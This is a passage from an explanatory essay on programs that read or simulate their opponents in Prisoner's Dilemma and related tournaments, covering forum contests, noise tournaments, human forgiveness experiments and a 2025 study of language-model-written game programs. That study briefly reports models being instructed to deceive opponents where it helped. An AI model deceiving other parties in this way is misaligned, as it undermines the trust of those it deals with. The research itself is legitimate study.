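of games, compared with 50% for a one-run copier. Against Sy's program, which cooperates 20% of the time, the tests make almost no difference. They lower the cooperation rate from 20% to 19.2%.

Another reader suggested running the opponent about ten times and following the majority, but treating the opponent as random if the result was close. Suppose a program treats four to six cooperative runs as close and defects against random opponents. It then cooperates only after at least seven cooperative runs. The binomial probabilities for this rule are as follows:

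| Opponent's cooperation probability | One-run copier cooperates | Ten-run rule cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 17.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 98.7% |

The rule would have handled the random leaders well and rarely punished an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time. One participant wrote that he would have tested for randomness in a loop if he had expected so many random programs, but loops were awkward in Scheme, the language the tournament required. Like any rule that needs many runs, this one works only against opponents that seldom run the program's code in return.

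### Looking ahead in repeated games

The forum's members held a second tournament in 2014, with matches of 100 rounds. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* notes that programs in this tournament could simulate their opponents in a protected environment, using a ready-made tool. They also saw their opponent's real moves, so they could respond to past defections without running the opponent's code. Simulation was most useful for predicting later moves. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, but a program that simulates the final rounds can find that its opponent will defect, and defect first.

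Eight of the entries always cooperated when they played a copy of themselves. AnderBot sometimes defected at random, so two copies of it cooperated only until one defected by chance, and then both defected for the rest of the match. More simulation wouldn't have prevented this, because AnderBot was responding to a move its opponent had actually made, and it had no rule for forgiving a defection.

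The 2020 tournament in *The Darwin Game* used a different game. Each turn, both players chose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each player scored their own number. Otherwise, neither scored. A match lasted at least 100 turns, and programs that scored well had more copies in the next round.

The entrant who allowed at most two opening parentheses in an opponent's code planned his moves by simulation. His program tested every sequence of 2s and 3s it could play over the next few turns against the opponent's code and chose the one with the best predicted outcome. He expected good opponents to randomize, which would make these predictions useless.

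His reason is that two deterministic programs can get stuck making the same moves in this game. The best arrangement for two equal players is to take turns playing 2 and 3, which gives each an average of 2.5. If they alternate in step instead, both play 3 and score nothing, then both play 2 and score 2, for an average of 1. A random choice can break this pattern, so a program designed to cooperate has a good reason to be unpredictable here, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

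Averaging over repeated runs would have taken a lot of computation. Looking five turns ahead means testing 2⁵ = 32 sequences, and running each one ten times would take 320 simulations per turn, or 32,000 in a 100-turn match. The entrant gave up on simulating randomizing opponents and responded to their real moves instead. In the early rounds, for example, his program gave way to an opponent that had played 3 ten times in a row. He also added random choices to his own code, expecting them to protect it from other simulators.

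### Programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs. In their main experiments, two copies of the model Kimi K2 played ten meta-rounds. In each meta-round, each copy submitted a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each copy could study its opponent's previous code and the results so far. The researchers told some models to maximize their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive their opponent where it helped.

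The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and score a point for each coin they collect. If the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and ended up as variants of tit for tat. In both games, the programs used their opponent's code most in the first meta-round. After that, the models mostly adapted by rewriting their programs between meta-rounds, and the programs relied more on the opponent's moves.

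The study doesn't count how many programs ran their opponent's code or made random choices. Both may have been possible, since the programs received the opponent's code as text and could use Python's random number generator. The researchers measured how much the opponent's code influenced each program, but this measure doesn't distinguish running the code from searching it for certain words.

One program in the Coin Game predicted the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves, then picked the move with the best result. The model had copied the opponent's rule from the previous meta-round into its program, after noting that the rule involved no randomness, and the program used this copy instead of running the code it received. One prediction per move was therefore enough, as long as the opponent hadn't changed its program in the meantime.

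Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether language models can predict a program's behaviour by reading it. They took 239 strategies from the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked the models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Across the models, accuracy was significantly lower for the 85 strategies that randomize than for the 154 that don't. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

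Part of this gap may come from the answer key. The researchers obtained the correct answers by running each strategy for ten rounds. A strategy that defects at random 5% of the time gets through ten rounds without defecting in

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of matches. If each strategy played only one match, a model could have understood such a program perfectly and still have given the "wrong" answer. The test would then have made the same mistake as a program that judges its opponent by a single run.

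In a smaller experiment, pairs of DeepSeek-V3 models wrote programs that cooperate with similar code instead of requiring an exact match. The models didn't coordinate, yet their programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This is encouraging for players who can't agree on identical code, although the shared instructions and model probably made similar programs more likely.

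Two later studies avoid repeated sampling. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) fixes a library of eight programs and proves the outcome of every pairing in Lean, a computer proof checker. The library includes a version of tit for tat and programs that always cooperate or always defect. A proved outcome has no sampling error, but the programs must be simple enough to prove things about. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in ordinary prose, and a language model interprets them. The strategies don't run as code, so any mistaken retaliation would have to come from the model's interpretation.

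### Noise without access to code

Much more data exists on repeated games in which players see only each other's moves. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, entered 176 strategies from the Axelrod library in tournaments of 200-turn matches. The rules barred strategies from inspecting their opponents. Harper and colleagues ran the tournament 50,000 times without noise and 50,000 times with a 5% chance of flipping each move, so luck hardly affects the average scores.

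Without noise, many strategies cooperated with each other throughout and earned 3 points per turn. Noise of 5% disrupted this cooperation: the best average score fell from 2.96 to 2.57, and the strategy that had won without noise dropped out of the top fifteen. That strategy looks up its next move in a table, using the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. Harper and colleagues suggest that two recent rounds aren't enough in a noisy game, because the same few moves could be a probing defection, an apology or a retaliation.

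The Desired Belief Strategy, which analyses its opponent's behaviour and allows for accidents, came first in at least three quarters of the noisy tournaments. With its default settings, however, it didn't win when only 1% of moves were flipped. Harper and colleagues point out that it has a setting for the expected amount of noise. A program that samples its opponent has the same problem, since the right tolerance margin depends on how often innocent programs defect.

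Forgiveness wasn't essential for a good result. A version of tit for tat that defects forever after two defections in a row came ninth out of 176. Many strategies in the field would have exploited a more forgiving one, so a harsh strategy could make up for some of the cooperation it lost.

Such rankings depend heavily on the opponents. *A new preprint*, a 2025 blog post by one of the library's maintainers, describes a tournament of more than 250 strategies in which the best strategy from Axelrod's second tournament finished only 16th. But when the researchers added up to four new strategies to Axelrod's original field, tit for tat still won a large share of the tournaments. The post recommends generosity in noisy games, in line with Wu and Axelrod's results, but also advises players to adapt to how cooperative the field is.

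These results apply to programs that simulate their opponents only if the errors appear when one program runs another. The winning strategy also learns from up to 200 real moves, whereas a program that runs its opponent once and copies the result has only one simulated move to learn from. Two programs that simulate each other can't easily collect many more.

### People who let the first defection pass

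To study how people respond to mistakes, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had 384 participants play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, which corresponds to a grounding probability of 1/8. In the main treatments, the computer flipped each chosen move with probability 1/8. Participants learned when it had flipped their own move but not when it had flipped their partner's, so they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

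Where the payoffs made cooperation a possible equilibrium, participants were much more lenient with noise. They cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without noise. Few used ordinary tit for tat. The most common cooperative strategies punished only after two or three defections, and many later returned to cooperation. In these treatments, cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones.

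A low error rate did not visibly reduce cooperation. With the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, participants cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% with an error rate of 1/16, and 59% with an error rate of 1/8. FORRT's entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication from 2016 as successful because it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

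One of the most common strategies, tit for two tats, defects only if the partner defected in both of the last two rounds. Suppose that the partner always means to cooperate but has an error rate of 1/8. Tit for tat then punishes an accident in 12.5% of rounds, while tit for two tats does so in only

(1/8)² ≈ 1.6%.

A program can use the same rule by running its opponent twice and defecting only if both runs defect. If the opponent doesn't run the first program in turn, and each run defects with probability 1/8, the false-alarm rate is again 1.6%.

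This leniency is safer in a program game than in a repeated game, where Bob can exploit tit for two tats by defecting every other round. He never defects twice in a row, so Ann never punishes him. In the game where each player gives 3 or keeps 1, he earns 3.5 per round instead of 3. Fudenberg and colleagues included this alternating strategy because it exploits lenient strategies. But if Ann's program runs Bob's twice with independent random numbers, he can't arrange for exactly one of the runs to defect, and his gain is at most about 0.08, as calculated earlier. If her program instead checks two successive time steps, he can alternate again.

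Waiting for more evidence is also riskier for a participant than for Ann. A participant who lets the first defection pass may lose money in the next round while finding out whether it was an accident. Ann's program can record dozens of simulated defections before it acts, using only computing time.
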